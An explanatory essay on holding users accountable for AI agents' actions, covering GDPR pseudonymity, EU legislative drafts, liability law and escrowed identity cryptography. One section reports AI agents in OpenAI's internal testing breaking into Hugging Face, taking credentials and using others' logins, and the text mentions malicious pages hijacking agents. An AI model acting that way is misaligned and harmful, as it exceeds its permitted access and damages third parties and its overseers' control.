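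This closely describes escrowed linkage, with the linking party in place of the internet provider. A hotel that can ask a court to open 7731 has a legal means of identifying the user, so the number is probably personal data from the first booking, before any dispute. The scheme is meant to make users accountable, which requires a linking record that the hotel can realistically use. Being able to use that record also brings the hotel's logs under the GDPR.

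The Court does not count a means of identification if the risk is insignificant in reality, because the law prohibits identification or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. A hotel might argue that the risk is insignificant because nobody goes to court over a cancelled room, particularly if the linking party is on another continent. That argument is weak if the hotel joined the scheme because it can have pseudonyms opened. It would be stronger if the scheme opened pseudonyms only for police investigating serious crimes, and stronger still if the linking party forwarded claims and paid compensation without ever naming anyone.

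Stalla-Bourdillon, writing before the Court ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, argues that when pseudonymised data flows back to the organisation that holds the originals, there are good grounds for assessing both organisations together. Data flowed back to the SRB in this way, and a hotel creates the same flow when it sends 7731 and its booking logs to a linking party. In *Scania* (2023), the Court had already treated vehicle identification numbers as indirectly personal data for a manufacturer that passes them to businesses able to identify the owner. By the same logic, the hotel should assume that it is handling personal data when it asks for an opening, even if it could argue otherwise until then.

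### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a recipient-by-recipient test to Article 4(1), as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. According to the National Law Review's report on the draft, this would hold even if another organisation could identify the person. The proposal would also have given the Commission the power to set technical criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

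Under the proposal, the test for an agent's pseudonym would have focused on what the hotel could find out, rather than what anyone could. White & Case (2026), a law firm, notes that the new test would have replaced the existing recital's reference to "all" the means reasonably likely to be used. *Breyer* might have remained good law, since the hotel itself could apply to a court. A hotel with no right to do so could have argued much more easily that the pseudonym was not personal data in its hands.

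In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS objected to a definition that sets out what personal data isn't rather than what it is, and to the Commission deciding the reach of data protection law through technical criteria. The member states agreed. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, dropped both the new definition and the Commission's power, and called for EDPB guidelines instead. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

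The Council of the EU then began to reintroduce the narrower test without changing the general definition. In April its presidency proposed a new Article 29a, which would move parts of Recital 26 into the binding text and have the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying someone. In June the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to a third party that can identify the person, as a hotel does when it asks for an opening. By September, according to Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026), the draft provided that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

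The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable. Its summary does not mention whether the September sentence survived. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the two can start only after that. As of December 2026, the GDPR's definitions are therefore unchanged, and *EDPS v SRB* is the best guide to what they mean.

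### The two readings and the service's logs

Regulators and industry both accept that judgment, but they draw different lessons from it.

Regulators read the law more strictly than the Court does. Under the 2025 draft guidelines, pseudonymised data is personal if the controller or "another person" could reasonably be expected to combine it with the linking record, even when different organisations hold the two. The EDPB has since moved towards the Court's position. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, describes its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) as recipient-specific, so one organisation's anonymous data may be another's personal data. The EDPB remains stricter mostly about proof. An organisation that wants to treat its data as anonymous must show that it can't identify anyone, taking into account cross-checking, legal routes and whoever might receive the data next.

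On the narrower reading, which many businesses and their lawyers prefer, whether a pseudonym is personal data depends on whether its holder can identify the person behind it. A service that has neither the linking record nor a practical way to get it holds no personal data, and the data protection duties fall on the organisation that issued the pseudonym. White & Case argue that the broad interpretation of *Breyer* made firms treat a lot of information as personal and restricted its use. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which criticises the Council's decision to drop the Commission's test, predicts that data protection authorities will read any exemption narrowly if they are left to interpret it.

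Under the stricter reading, a hotel that logs agents' pseudonyms has to do roughly what it already does for its guests' data:

- It needs a legal basis. The obvious one is its legitimate interest in preventing abuse, and the EDPB accepts that pseudonymisation can help to justify relying on this.
- It has to set a deletion date. A log that is useful for a dispute over 400 reservations is harder to justify five years later.
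- It has to tell users what it keeps, perhaps in a notice that the agent can fetch, and respond to those who can prove that a number is theirs.
- It needs a separate justification for sharing a blocklist with other hotels.

If 7731 is personal data, repeated searches for step-free rooms beside a cancer hospital may count as health data, which Article 9 protects more strictly. The hotel would then have good reason to log the agent's number and booking times but leave out what the agent asked for.

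On the narrower reading, the hotel could keep the same log forever, analyse it or sell it, and the user would have no right to see it. But the log could suddenly become personal data if a guest checked in under a real name, data leaked from the linking party, or a court application succeeded. The hotel would then need a legal basis for records it had collected without one. The narrower reading also gives services a reason to give up accountability, because a hotel with no right to have a pseudonym opened has a stronger claim that its logs are anonymous.

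For a hotel in a scheme that offers openings, the stricter reading is safer to plan for and, given *Breyer*, more likely to apply. Under that reading, the hotel can still keep the signed requests and booking times as evidence until the period for bringing a claim has passed, then delete them. If the number belongs to the travel company as a whole, and the log holds no guest names or other details about users, the hotel can keep the log indefinitely.

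## What it takes to hold someone accountable for an agent's action

The hotel can use its logs on agent 7731 to pursue a claim only if someone is obliged to answer it. Whether the user must be the one to answer, and whether the hotel must learn anyone's name, depends on what the hotel wants done about the 400 reservations.

### What the hotel might want

| What the hotel wants | What it needs | Does it need a legal name? |
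|---|---|---|
| To reach someone | An address that forwards messages to a person who can act on them | No |
| To stop the agent | The identifier of the running copy, and someone able to halt it | No |
| To keep it out | A pseudonym that the operator cannot cheaply replace | No |
| To recover its losses | Money held in advance, or a solvent party that owes it | Only the payer's, if the payer refuses to pay |
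| To have someone punished | A deposit or access to take away, or a defendant | Yes, if a court is to do it |

The hotel can block 7731 on its own site within seconds, but the agent may then move to another hotel's site. To stop it altogether, the hotel has to reach the travel company, or the AI lab, which can suspend the account. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists not knowing whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system as a separate problem from not knowing whom to investigate. On the night of the 400 reservations, a contact address that somebody answers would probably help the hotel more than a name it could get in six months.

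Banning agent 7731 does little if the same person can return as agent 7732, and He and colleagues concede that their scheme allows this. Reputation doesn't carry over between agents either, so repeat offenders look new. But the body that issues the credentials may know which agents belong to the same person, in which case it can block them all without naming that person.

Punishing someone doesn't always require knowing who they are. In *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (2011), Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues compared existing definitions of accountability and found no agreement. The computer scientist Butler Lampson, for example, defined it as the ability to hold an entity responsible for its actions, which suggests knowing who the entity is. Under the definition they favour, however, someone is accountable under a policy if, whenever they violate it, there is some positive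 probability that they are or could be punished. Nobody has to identify the violator or even notice the violation, so having software automatically confiscate a deposit would qualify.

This definition may be too weak, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €10 would satisfy it. Feigenbaum and colleagues themselves consider whether "deterrence" is the better word. Deterring future offenders does not recover the money a hotel has already lost.

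### Whether only attribution supports a legal remedy

He and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They distinguish four conceptions of accountability for agents:

- Transparency: operators or the public can continuously observe what agents do.
- Reputation: each agent has a lasting public identity and a track record, and others use these to decide whether to deal with it.
- Prevention: permissions, limits and sandboxes block harmful actions before they happen.
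- Attribution: a reliable path leads from a harmful action to a definite legal person, and only due process opens it.

He and colleagues argue that transparency, reputation, prevention and attribution are all useful, but only attribution has legal force. With transparency alone, one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". If an agent harms a hotel, a bad reputation may warn other hotels but doesn't compensate that one. Prevention always misses some harms, and those are the ones that end up in court. Attribution must also identify one specific person or company, so a statistical guess about who probably ran the agent is not enough. They limit the claim to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud, injury and breach of contract.

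The claim doesn't require the hotel to find the user. When a travel company runs the agent, the hotel may only need to trace the action to that company, because He and colleagues count companies as legal persons that can answer for an agent.

A deposit is a better test, because it can compensate the hotel even if nobody can trace the agent to a person. Suppose the hotel holds €20 for every open reservation and keeps the money if the agent cancels late. A family booking one room ties up €20, while an agent making 400 reservations puts €8,000 at risk. The hotel doesn't need a court, and an operator who thinks the hotel kept the money wrongly has to come forward and dispute it. This works because the hotel can estimate the loss from an empty room in advance. It would not work for an agent that copied the hotel's guest list, because the damage could be many times any deposit a customer would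 accept.

Insurance covers larger losses. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an insurance company could assume responsibility for some of an agent's actions. The agent's credential might name an insurer that covers 7731 for up to €50,000. The hotel would claim from the insurer, which knows its policyholder and can raise the premium or cancel the policy. This is still attribution in He and colleagues' terms, but the action is traced to a company that agreed in advance to be identified.

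Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a victim of a defective product who can't identify a liable company in the EU can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month becomes liable itself. An identity scheme could adopt this rule for linking parties by contract, although it wasn't written for them. A linking party could then protect a user by paying the hotel instead of naming them.

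He and colleagues are therefore right that a lawsuit needs a defendant, but the hotel can often get its money without a lawsuit, or by suing someone other than the user. Their argument is strongest for deliberate harm, where someone has to be able to find the person responsible. Insurers usually exclude such harm, and the loss of an €8,000 deposit won't deter a fraudster who expects to steal €100,000.

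### From the action to the agent, and from the agent to a person

Anyone bringing a claim over an agent's action has to prove that the agent took the action and that a particular person or company answers for the agent. The signed booking requests the hotel received connect the reservations to 7731, and the linking record connects 7731 to the travel company. If the linking party has lost its record, the hotel can prove what 7731 did but not who should pay. Even with that record, the travel company can deny that its agent made the bookings if the hotel has only its own unsigned log.

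Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for checking the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or to particular actions. Neither step requires publishing the identity. They compare identity binding to car licence plates, which let a registry find a driver whom other motorists can't name.

How well the hotel can prove the action depends on how often the agent has to show its credential. He and colleagues describe a range of options above no record at all:

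- Per session: the agent proves its credential once, when it connects. The hotel can show that 7731 was on the site between two and three in the morning, but only its own logs show what happened in that hour.
- Per call: the agent attaches a fresh proof to each request that needs one. For 400 reservations and 400 cancellations, the hotel would have 800 proofs.
- Per message: the agent also signs each message within the session, so the hotel can prove which dates and rooms it asked for.

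More frequent checks also let a service stop an agent sooner. If the issuer withdraws the credential after the fiftieth reservation, a hotel that checks every call will refuse the fifty-first, while one that checks only at the start of a session may accept all 400.

Each proof reduces privacy by adding to the history under 7731. Recording every action may also be impractical. Chan and colleagues doubt that linking individual mouse clicks to agents is feasible, and ask whether it would be better to link groups of actions. A hotel could reasonably require proofs for confirming and cancelling a booking but not for searching. It would then have evidence of the actions that cost it money, without a signed record of every search for a step-free room.

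Signatures prove nothing about actions an agent takes outside the signed channel. If the agent made the bookings by phoning the front desk, the hotel would need phone records and witnesses, as it would with a human caller. He et al. accept this limit.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found they had the same incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. For several days, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that the agents came from OpenAI's internal testing of its models.

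Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company used AI to reconstruct an attack on its systems from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible and which credentials the agents had touched, but did not know which model powered them, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody could download. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

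OpenAI had the other half of the evidence but hadn't recognised it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in one of its tests, but nothing yet connected that activity to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company.

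OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, and the two companies compared findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same third-party account and the network name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported this as the answer to a question Hugging Face had left open the week before.

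OpenAI had built the models and was running them for its own purposes, so there was no separate user to protect and little doubt about which company was accountable. The difficulty was linking the actions to the agents. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The companies connected their investigations because OpenAI noticed something wrong, kept the files and contacted Hugging Face. An operator with something to hide might have done none of that.

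Even a perfect real-name register of account holders would not have solved the case, because it would have led investigators to people whose logins the agents had taken. The agents had used a stranger's exposed login to store files at the third company. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reports that outside investigators traced earlier activity to the same source, and that the agents had then used two compromised Hugging Face accounts.

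Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigation, using platform records, payment trails and court orders, can solve individual cases like this one. They worry about volume, because each incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work. They propose a way to search AI companies' logs for the session behind an agent.

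### Developer, deployer or user

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the term "thin identity" for tying each of an AI's actions to an accountable human. It illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man's phone offers to speed up his home internet, and he taps "Yes". His assistant creates 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's wifi. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the connection.

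The FBI has traced the action to a real person within months, but he may have known less about it than anyone else involved. Arbel and colleagues treat identification as a first step, needed before anyone can ask whether a human did something wrong. The law would then look for the people best able to control the agent. Similarly, Chan and colleagues say that when an agent is used at work, the employee using it, the manager who reviews its actions and their employer might all bear some responsibility. A linking record that names only the employee would be accurate but would omit the party best able to pay.

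The EU's AI Act sets out who must follow its rules, but it doesn't settle who must compensate a hotel harmed by an agent's action. The Act puts duties on the "provider", which is roughly the developer, and on the "deployer", which uses an AI system under its own authority. A travel company that offers an agent under its own name may be both. Someone who runs an agent at home to book a holiday is usually neither, because the Act's definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

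The Product Liability Directive does provide compensation. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Software counts as a product, and DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, notes that a recital expressly treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if nobody was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also seek compensation from its importer or authorised representative.

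Several of its rules suit agents well. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer, which might include a travel company that turned a general-purpose agent into a bulk-booking tool. When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, which can then seek a share from the others. A third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the victim gets, so the developer of a defective agent still owes full compensation if a malicious web page hijacks it. The three-year limit on claims starts only once the victim knows, or should know, who the liable company is. Hiding that company behind a pseudonym would therefore not use up the three years, although the claim normally expires after ten years anyway.

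Yet the hotel could not claim for its empty rooms under the European Union's directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, with exclusions for professional property and data. The developer of an agent that deleted somebody's family photographs might fall under these rules. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could leave out the agents that people are most likely to run at home.

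The hotel must rely on contract law and national rules on fault, which the directive doesn't change. These differ between countries, but responsibility would usually depend on what went wrong. If the travel company set no limit on open reservations, the hotel has a good case against the company. If the user told the agent to fill the hotel with fake bookings, the hotel would most obviously sue the user, though the company may have to explain why its agent obeyed. If the model made a mistake that no sensible instruction would have prevented, the lab may share the blame, but the hotel would find that hard to prove from outside. Only the case of fake bookings clearly calls for the user's name. Since the hotel can't see what went wrong, a scheme that reveals the user's identity first may expose someone who wasn't at fault.

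Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", to make the agent's side easier to sue. AI agents would run it, identifiable humans would own it, and it would hold assets and face lawsuits in its own name. Every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate unique to that company. The hotel could then recover its losses from the A-corp, and would need to pursue the owners only if the company's money ran out or the owners were at fault. No legal system recognises such a company yet, and the hotel would depend on someone having put enough money into the A-corp.

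### When the trace ends with the wrong party

An agent can hand parts of its work to sub-agents. In the system that He and colleagues describe, sub-agents that work through the same connecting software sign with their parent's key, so all their signatures are identical to the parent's. If one of 20 sub-agents made all 400 reservations, the hotel could prove only that an agent in the group made them. That is enough to bill for the reservations, because the same person is responsible for all 20 sub-agents. But the fault would be hard to find, and withdrawing the shared credential would also stop the 19 sub-agents that did nothing wrong.

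Separate keys create the opposite problem, because the hotel may not realise that the sub-agents belong together. Twenty agents making reservations look like 20 ordinary customers. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that each new agent's identifier should link to the identifier of the agent that created it, so that investigators could follow the chain back to the original agent. They noted in 2025 that current access tokens can't do this, because each token is valid at one service and doesn't record which agent created which.

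If several companies share a signing key, a valid signature doesn't establish which of them acted, and each can blame the others. A key shared by all of one travel company's customers does less harm, because the company can still search its own records for the customer responsible.

Even when every key and record is correct, a trace may not reach the person who controlled the agent if it leads to a straw principal, a real, verified person who has lent, sold or lost their identity. Suppose a student passes an identity check, links an agent to the result and sells control of the agent for €50. The buyer makes the 400 reservations, but the trace leads to the student, who has no money and has never heard of the hotel. The student may bear some of the blame for selling the identity but would bear none if a thief had used it, and the linking record would look the same in both cases.

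He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, because every real-name registration system has produced one. Their design makes the trade more attractive, since it checks a person's identity once and then lets that person link any number of agents. Repeating the check for each agent would raise the price of a verified identity, but it would also burden every honest user and wouldn't stop sellers who were willing to take it again. Limiting how many agents one identity can support might do more, at least against operators who need hundreds.

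Deposits and insurance work better than names when the named person is a straw fronting for someone else. The hotel keeps its €20 per reservation no matter who paid it, and an insurer still owes the money if its policyholder is a straw, unless the policy excludes fraud. For crimes that no deposit would cover, investigators would have to treat the straw as a witness and trace the buyer through payments and messages.

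## How a two-layer scheme with escrowed linkage works

If the hotel needs a name to pursue its claim, someone must have recorded that name before the agent made its first booking, and the hotel needs to know that the record exists without seeing it. *Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997) describes how to do this. One party hides its identity from another but hands over information from which an authorised third party could work it out, and the recipient gets a guarantee that the third party can do so. A fuller version published a year later gives the example of a parking garage. The owner normally needs to know only whether a driver is entitled to park, but after a murder there one night, the owner has good reason to ask who was inside.

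In a two-layer scheme for agents, the hotel deals with a pseudonym, and the user's verified identity is kept elsewhere. Under escrowed linkage, a linking party withholds the link between the two and releases it only under stated conditions. Kilian and Petrank argue that this can increase privacy, because a service that cannot learn more later will tend to demand everything at the start. Their argument is reasonable for a hotel that would otherwise ask for a passport, but for one that currently lets agents in unchecked, escrow adds a new way to identify users.

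### From the identity check to revocation

Suppose the user runs the agent at home. The other parties are the hotel, the linking party and an issuer, which checks identities and signs credentials.

1. The user shows the issuer a passport. The issuer checks it and opens a file with the user's name and address.
2. The user's software generates a secret key and sends the issuer a matching public value. The issuer signs that value, which makes it a credential, and files it next to the name. The secret key never leaves the user's side.
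3. When the agent first visits the hotel's site, the software combines the secret key with the hotel's web address to produce a pseudonym, 7731. At an airline, the same key produces an unrelated number.
4. With each booking or cancellation, the agent sends a signed request, the pseudonym and a sealed copy of the user's public value, which only the linking party can unseal. It adds a proof that the issuer certified the sealed value and that the same key produced 7731. The signed part includes the time and the hotel's name, so nobody can replay the request later or elsewhere.
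5. The hotel's software checks the signature and the proof, accepts the request and logs everything it received.
6. After the 400 cancellations, the hotel blocks 7731, for which it needs nobody's help. It then sends the linking party the signed requests, one of the sealed values and an account of its losses.
7. If the complaint meets the scheme's conditions, the linking party unseals the value and asks the issuer whose it is. The issuer looks up the name.
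8. The issuer puts the public value on a list of withdrawn credentials. The agent can then no longer produce a valid proof for any service that checks the list.

The table shows what each party gains as the case proceeds.

| Step | User and agent | Issuer | Hotel | Linking party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity check | Passport | Name and address | Nothing | Only its own unsealing key |
| 2. Credential | Secret key, credential | The user's public value, filed with the name | Nothing | Nothing new |
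| 3. Pseudonym | 7731 for this hotel | Nothing new | 7731 | Nothing new |
| 4. Signed action | Copy of the request | Nothing new | Request, sealed value, proof | Nothing new |
| 5. Log | Nothing new | Nothing new | 800 signed requests under 7731 | Nothing new |
| 6. Complaint | Notice, if the rules require it | Nothing new | Copy of its complaint | Signed requests, a sealed value |
| 7. Opening | Notice, if the rules require it | The fact that someone has complained about this user | Whatever the rules release | The public value, then the name |
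| 8. Revocation | A credential that no longer works | An entry on the withdrawn list | The updated list | Nothing new |

Only the user's side has a complete list of the services the agent visited. The issuer takes no part after the second step, and the linking party learns about a booking only if someone complains. Kilian and Petrank call this separability, and suggest that a linking party could keep its hardware in a bank vault until somebody needs it. This largely addresses the concern that an identity broker would watch every transaction.

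The hotel must keep the sealed values as well as the pseudonym. If its log contains only "7731" and the booking times, the linking party has nothing to unseal.

The hotel cannot check whether a credential has been revoked by looking up 7731 on a list of public values, because the scheme exists to stop it matching the two. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) sketches a solution in which a coordinator publishes short fingerprints of two lists, one of valid registrations and one of withdrawn ones. The user's software then proves that its registration is on the valid list and not on the withdrawn one, without revealing which entry it is. The hotel needs current fingerprints, because if it checks against last week's, it will still admit an agent that lost its credential yesterday.

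### Naming the operator or hiding it

When a travel company runs the agent, the scheme can name the company openly and escrow only the user's identity, or it can escrow both identities.

If the scheme names the company, each request carries the company's signature and a sealed copy of the customer's identity. The hotel can pursue the company without having that identity unsealed, and most disputes would probably end there, provided the company can pay. The sealed identity matters mainly when the customer causes harm deliberately, as with the fake bookings.

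Sealing the identity helps even though the company already has a customer list, because the company's software must attach the sealed identity when it makes the booking, before anyone knows there will be a dispute. The company can't later say it has lost the record, or blame a customer who has closed their account. But every customer needs a credential from an independent issuer as well as an account with the company, which is a lot to require for a hotel booking. For small sums, the company's own list may be good enough.

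Agents that users run themselves need the version that escrows everything, because naming the operator would name the user. The hotel learns only that a verified person is responsible for 7731. It might reasonably ask such an agent for a larger deposit than it asks of a company it knows.

When a company runs the agent, hiding the company's name usually does more harm than good. The hotel loses its contact and can't consider the company's record, while the user gains little privacy because the name covers thousands of customers. But the name does reveal something about each customer if the company books travel only for cancer patients, or has only three customers. In those cases the agent could send two sealed values, one for the company and one for the user. The linking party would open the company's first, and open the user's only if the user turned out to be to blame.

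### A pseudonym for each service

The pseudonym layer goes back to *Security Without Identification* (Chaum, 1985), which warned that computerised records were laying the ground for a "dossier society". It proposed that people carry their own small computer, which would use a different digital pseudonym with each organisation. A pseudonym might last for one purchase at a shop or for years at a bank. Organisations would keep people's digitally signed messages as evidence, and an arbiter would side with an organisation only if it could produce a signature matching the pseudonym.

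Chaum's design has no linking party. Even if every organisation conspired, tapped every line and had unlimited computing power, they could not link the pseudonyms. The arbiter could establish that 7731 made the bookings, but nobody holds a key that links 7731 to a name.

A simple way to generate such pseudonyms is

nym = F(k, s)

where k is the user's secret key, s is the service's name (for instance its web address), and F is a keyed function, one whose results look random to anybody without the key. The same k and s always give the same result, so the hotel recognises 7731 when it returns. A different s gives an unrelated number. Kermezis, Limniotis and Kolokotronis (2021), in *User-generated pseudonyms through Merkle trees*, build pseudonyms from keyed functions in this spirit, with no third party involved. The owner can prove that a pseudonym is theirs, but nobody can trace an owner who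 would rather not cooperate.

The formula alone leaves the hotel with a problem, because it can't distinguish a number that came from a certified key from one the agent made up. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026), in *bPk#*, a proposed redesign of Austria's national identifiers, use a function that allows a proof. It relies on arithmetic in which raising a number to a secret power is easy but recovering the power from the result is infeasible. The symbols are:

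- H, a public number that everyone uses;
- u, the user's secret key, and U = Hᵘ, the user's public value;
- t, a secret key for the service, and T = Hᵗ, the service's public value.

The user's software computes the pseudonym as nym = Tᵘ. For example, if H = 2, u = 5 and t = 3, then U = Hᵘ = 32 and T = Hᵗ = 8, and the pseudonym is 8⁵ = 32,768. Someone who knew the service key t and the user's public value U could compute the same number as Uᵗ = 32³ = 32,768. A public agency could use this to update a citizen's file while the citizen is absent, but a hotel could misuse it to run through a list of public values and match each one to a pseudonym. Krenn and colleagues therefore have a central authority generate the service keys and give t only to trusted agencies, inside secure hardware.

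Since the result depends only on the user and the service, each person has one pseudonym at each hotel, as long as the issuer refuses to give anyone a second credential. A user whom the hotel has banned as 7731 can't come back as 7732. However, all of one person's agents share the same number, so the hotel can't block a faulty agent and keep serving that person's other one. Adding an agent number to the formula would separate them, but it would also let users easily replace a banned identity again.

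### Sealing the identity and proving what is inside

The seal is a form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a public number but only the holder of the secret number can unlock it. Krenn and colleagues use the ElGamal method, as Kilian and Petrank did. The linking party picks a secret number x and publishes X = Kˣ, where K is another public number. To seal the public value U, the user's software picks a fresh random number r and computes two numbers:

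c₁ = Kʳ and c₂ = Xʳ · U

The linking party recovers U by dividing c₂ by c₁ˣ, which works because Xʳ and c₁ˣ both equal Kˣʳ and cancel out. For example, if K = 3, x = 2 and U = 32, then X = 9. A booking with r = 2 gives the pair 9 and 2,592, and the linking party calculates 2,592 ÷ 9² = 32. The next booking, with r = 3, gives 27 and 23,328, which also unseals to 32. The sealed values look unrelated, although they contain the same identity. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to guess the secrets.

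A dishonest user could seal nonsense, or a neighbour's public value. To rule this out, the software attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the hotel that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Krenn and colleagues' scheme, the software proves that it knows u, U, r and a signature σ such that:

- σ is the issuing authority's valid signature on U;
- U = Hᵘ, so the user has the secret key that belongs to U;
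- nym = Tᵘ, so the same key produced the pseudonym;
- c₁ and c₂ are a correct sealing of U.

The hotel checks the proof using only public numbers. If any of the four claims is false, the check fails and the hotel rejects the booking. A standard technique mixes the text of the booking request into the calculation, so the proof also serves as a signature on that request.

This is fast enough for ordinary use. On a mid-range laptop processor from 2022, Krenn and colleagues generated a pseudonym and its proof in about 5 milliseconds and checked one in under 8 milliseconds. At that speed, the hotel could check all 800 bookings and cancellations in roughly six seconds.

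Kilian and Petrank left open who decides when to unseal. In 2001, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* let the user and the service agree on a text stating the conditions for unsealing, and tied that text mathematically to the sealed value. For the hotel, the text might read "only if more than 50 reservations are cancelled within a day and a court approves". If somebody later changes 50 to 5, the linking party's check fails, but the check can't show whether a court really approved. A dishonest linking party can also skip the check, because its key unseals the value whether or not the conditions are met.

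Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also distinguish a global opening, which leads to the user's identity, from a local opening, which reveals only the pseudonym by which the organisation that issued the credential knows the user. If a travel company issued it, a local opening would tell the company which customer was involved, and the company could deal with that customer without the hotel learning the name.

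Their system also let a user show the same credential any number of times without going back to the issuer, and nobody could link the showings. Earlier practical credentials needed a new signature from the issuer for every unlinkable use. An agent that visits 30 hotels in a minute could hardly work without reusable, unlinkable credentials.

They also tried to stop people lending credentials. In their system, a user who shares one credential shares all the others too. This could deter a student from selling a verified identity for €50, because the buyer would also get everything else the student uses the system for. But it also makes hijacked AI agents more dangerous. An agent's software needs some access to the user's signing key, so an attacker who hijacks the agent through a malicious web page may be able to use all of the user's credentials. A safer design would keep the key in a separate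 program that signs only requests within limits the user has set.

### Group signatures and three guarantees

Cryptographers had already built most of these parts for another purpose. A group signature lets any member of a group sign on the group's behalf, so that outsiders learn only that some member signed, while a group manager can find out which one. Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced the idea in 1991, and Kilian and Petrank noticed that it gives most of what identity escrow needs. A modern version consists of five procedures:

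- Join: the user and the issuer run this together. The user ends up with a signing key, part of which only the user knows, and the issuer adds the user to its register.
- Sign(key, m): produces a signature σ on a message m, such as a booking request.
- Verify(gpk, m, σ): answers yes or no, using the group's public key gpk. The hotel runs this.
- Open(ok, m, σ): uses the secret opening key ok, and the register where necessary, to find the member i who signed. It also produces a proof τ that the answer is right.
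- Judge(gpk, i, m, σ, τ): lets anybody, including a court, check that proof.

Judge is needed because a linking party might lie about which user a sealed value belongs to. Without it, a court would have to take the linking party's word.

An ordinary group signature does not include a pseudonym, so a scheme for agents has to add one specific to each service. Without it, the hotel could trace an agent but could not recognise it on a later visit.

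Cryptographers judge such schemes by what an attacker can't do. Three properties matter here.

Unlinkability means that nobody without the opening key can show that two uses of a credential come from the same holder. Krenn and colleagues define it, under the name anonymity, as a guessing game. The attacker chooses two honest users, receives pseudonyms that all belong to one of them, and guesses which. The scheme passes if

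|P(correct guess) − ½| ≤ ε(λ)

where P is the probability, λ measures the length of the keys, and ε(λ) is a quantity that shrinks extremely fast as λ grows. In other words, the attacker does no better than tossing a coin. Palakodety separates unlinkability between services from unlinkability between visits to the same service. The two-layer scheme provides only the first, because the hotel has to recognise 7731 in order to block it.

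Traceability means that every signature the hotel accepts can be opened to identify a registered user. Even users who pool their keys can't produce a valid signature that opens to nobody.

Non-frameability means that nobody can make an action appear to come from someone who did not authorise it. The strength of this protection depends on who generates the keys. In the group signature that Kilian and Petrank build on, the user keeps part of the key, so the issuer and the linking party cannot forge a signature even if they work together. Kilian and Petrank argue for this informally but do not prove it. Krenn and colleagues prove non-frameability for their scheme, but they assume that the central authority is honest. Austrian law requires identifiers from birth, so the authority generates everyone's keys and, if corrupt, could sign as any citizen. An agent scheme does not need identifiers from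 birth, so it should let users generate their own keys.

Even the strongest version protects only the key. If a malicious page hijacks the agent and makes it book 400 rooms, the agent signs with the user's key, and Judge correctly returns yes. The cryptography cannot show that the user did not authorise the bookings, so a court would be wrong to treat an opening as proof of what the user wanted.

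### One holder, two holders or any two of three

The simplest linking record is a plain database of pseudonyms and names. It is cheap to run and works even if the hotel has kept only the number 7731. But anyone who copies the database can identify every user. Sealed values limit the damage, because someone who steals the linking party's key can identify only the users whose sealed values they also have, and those values are scattered among the services. Kilian and Petrank count this as a check on a rogue linking party, which can do little until a service sends it a sealed value.

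A second option is to split the link between two holders, as in the walkthrough above. The linking party can recover the public value, but only the issuer knows whose it is, so an opening needs both parties. Kilian and Petrank point out that if the issuer refuses to help or no longer exists, nobody can identify the user. They propose that the issuer keep sending the linking party an up-to-date copy of its register, but the linking party could then identify users on its own.

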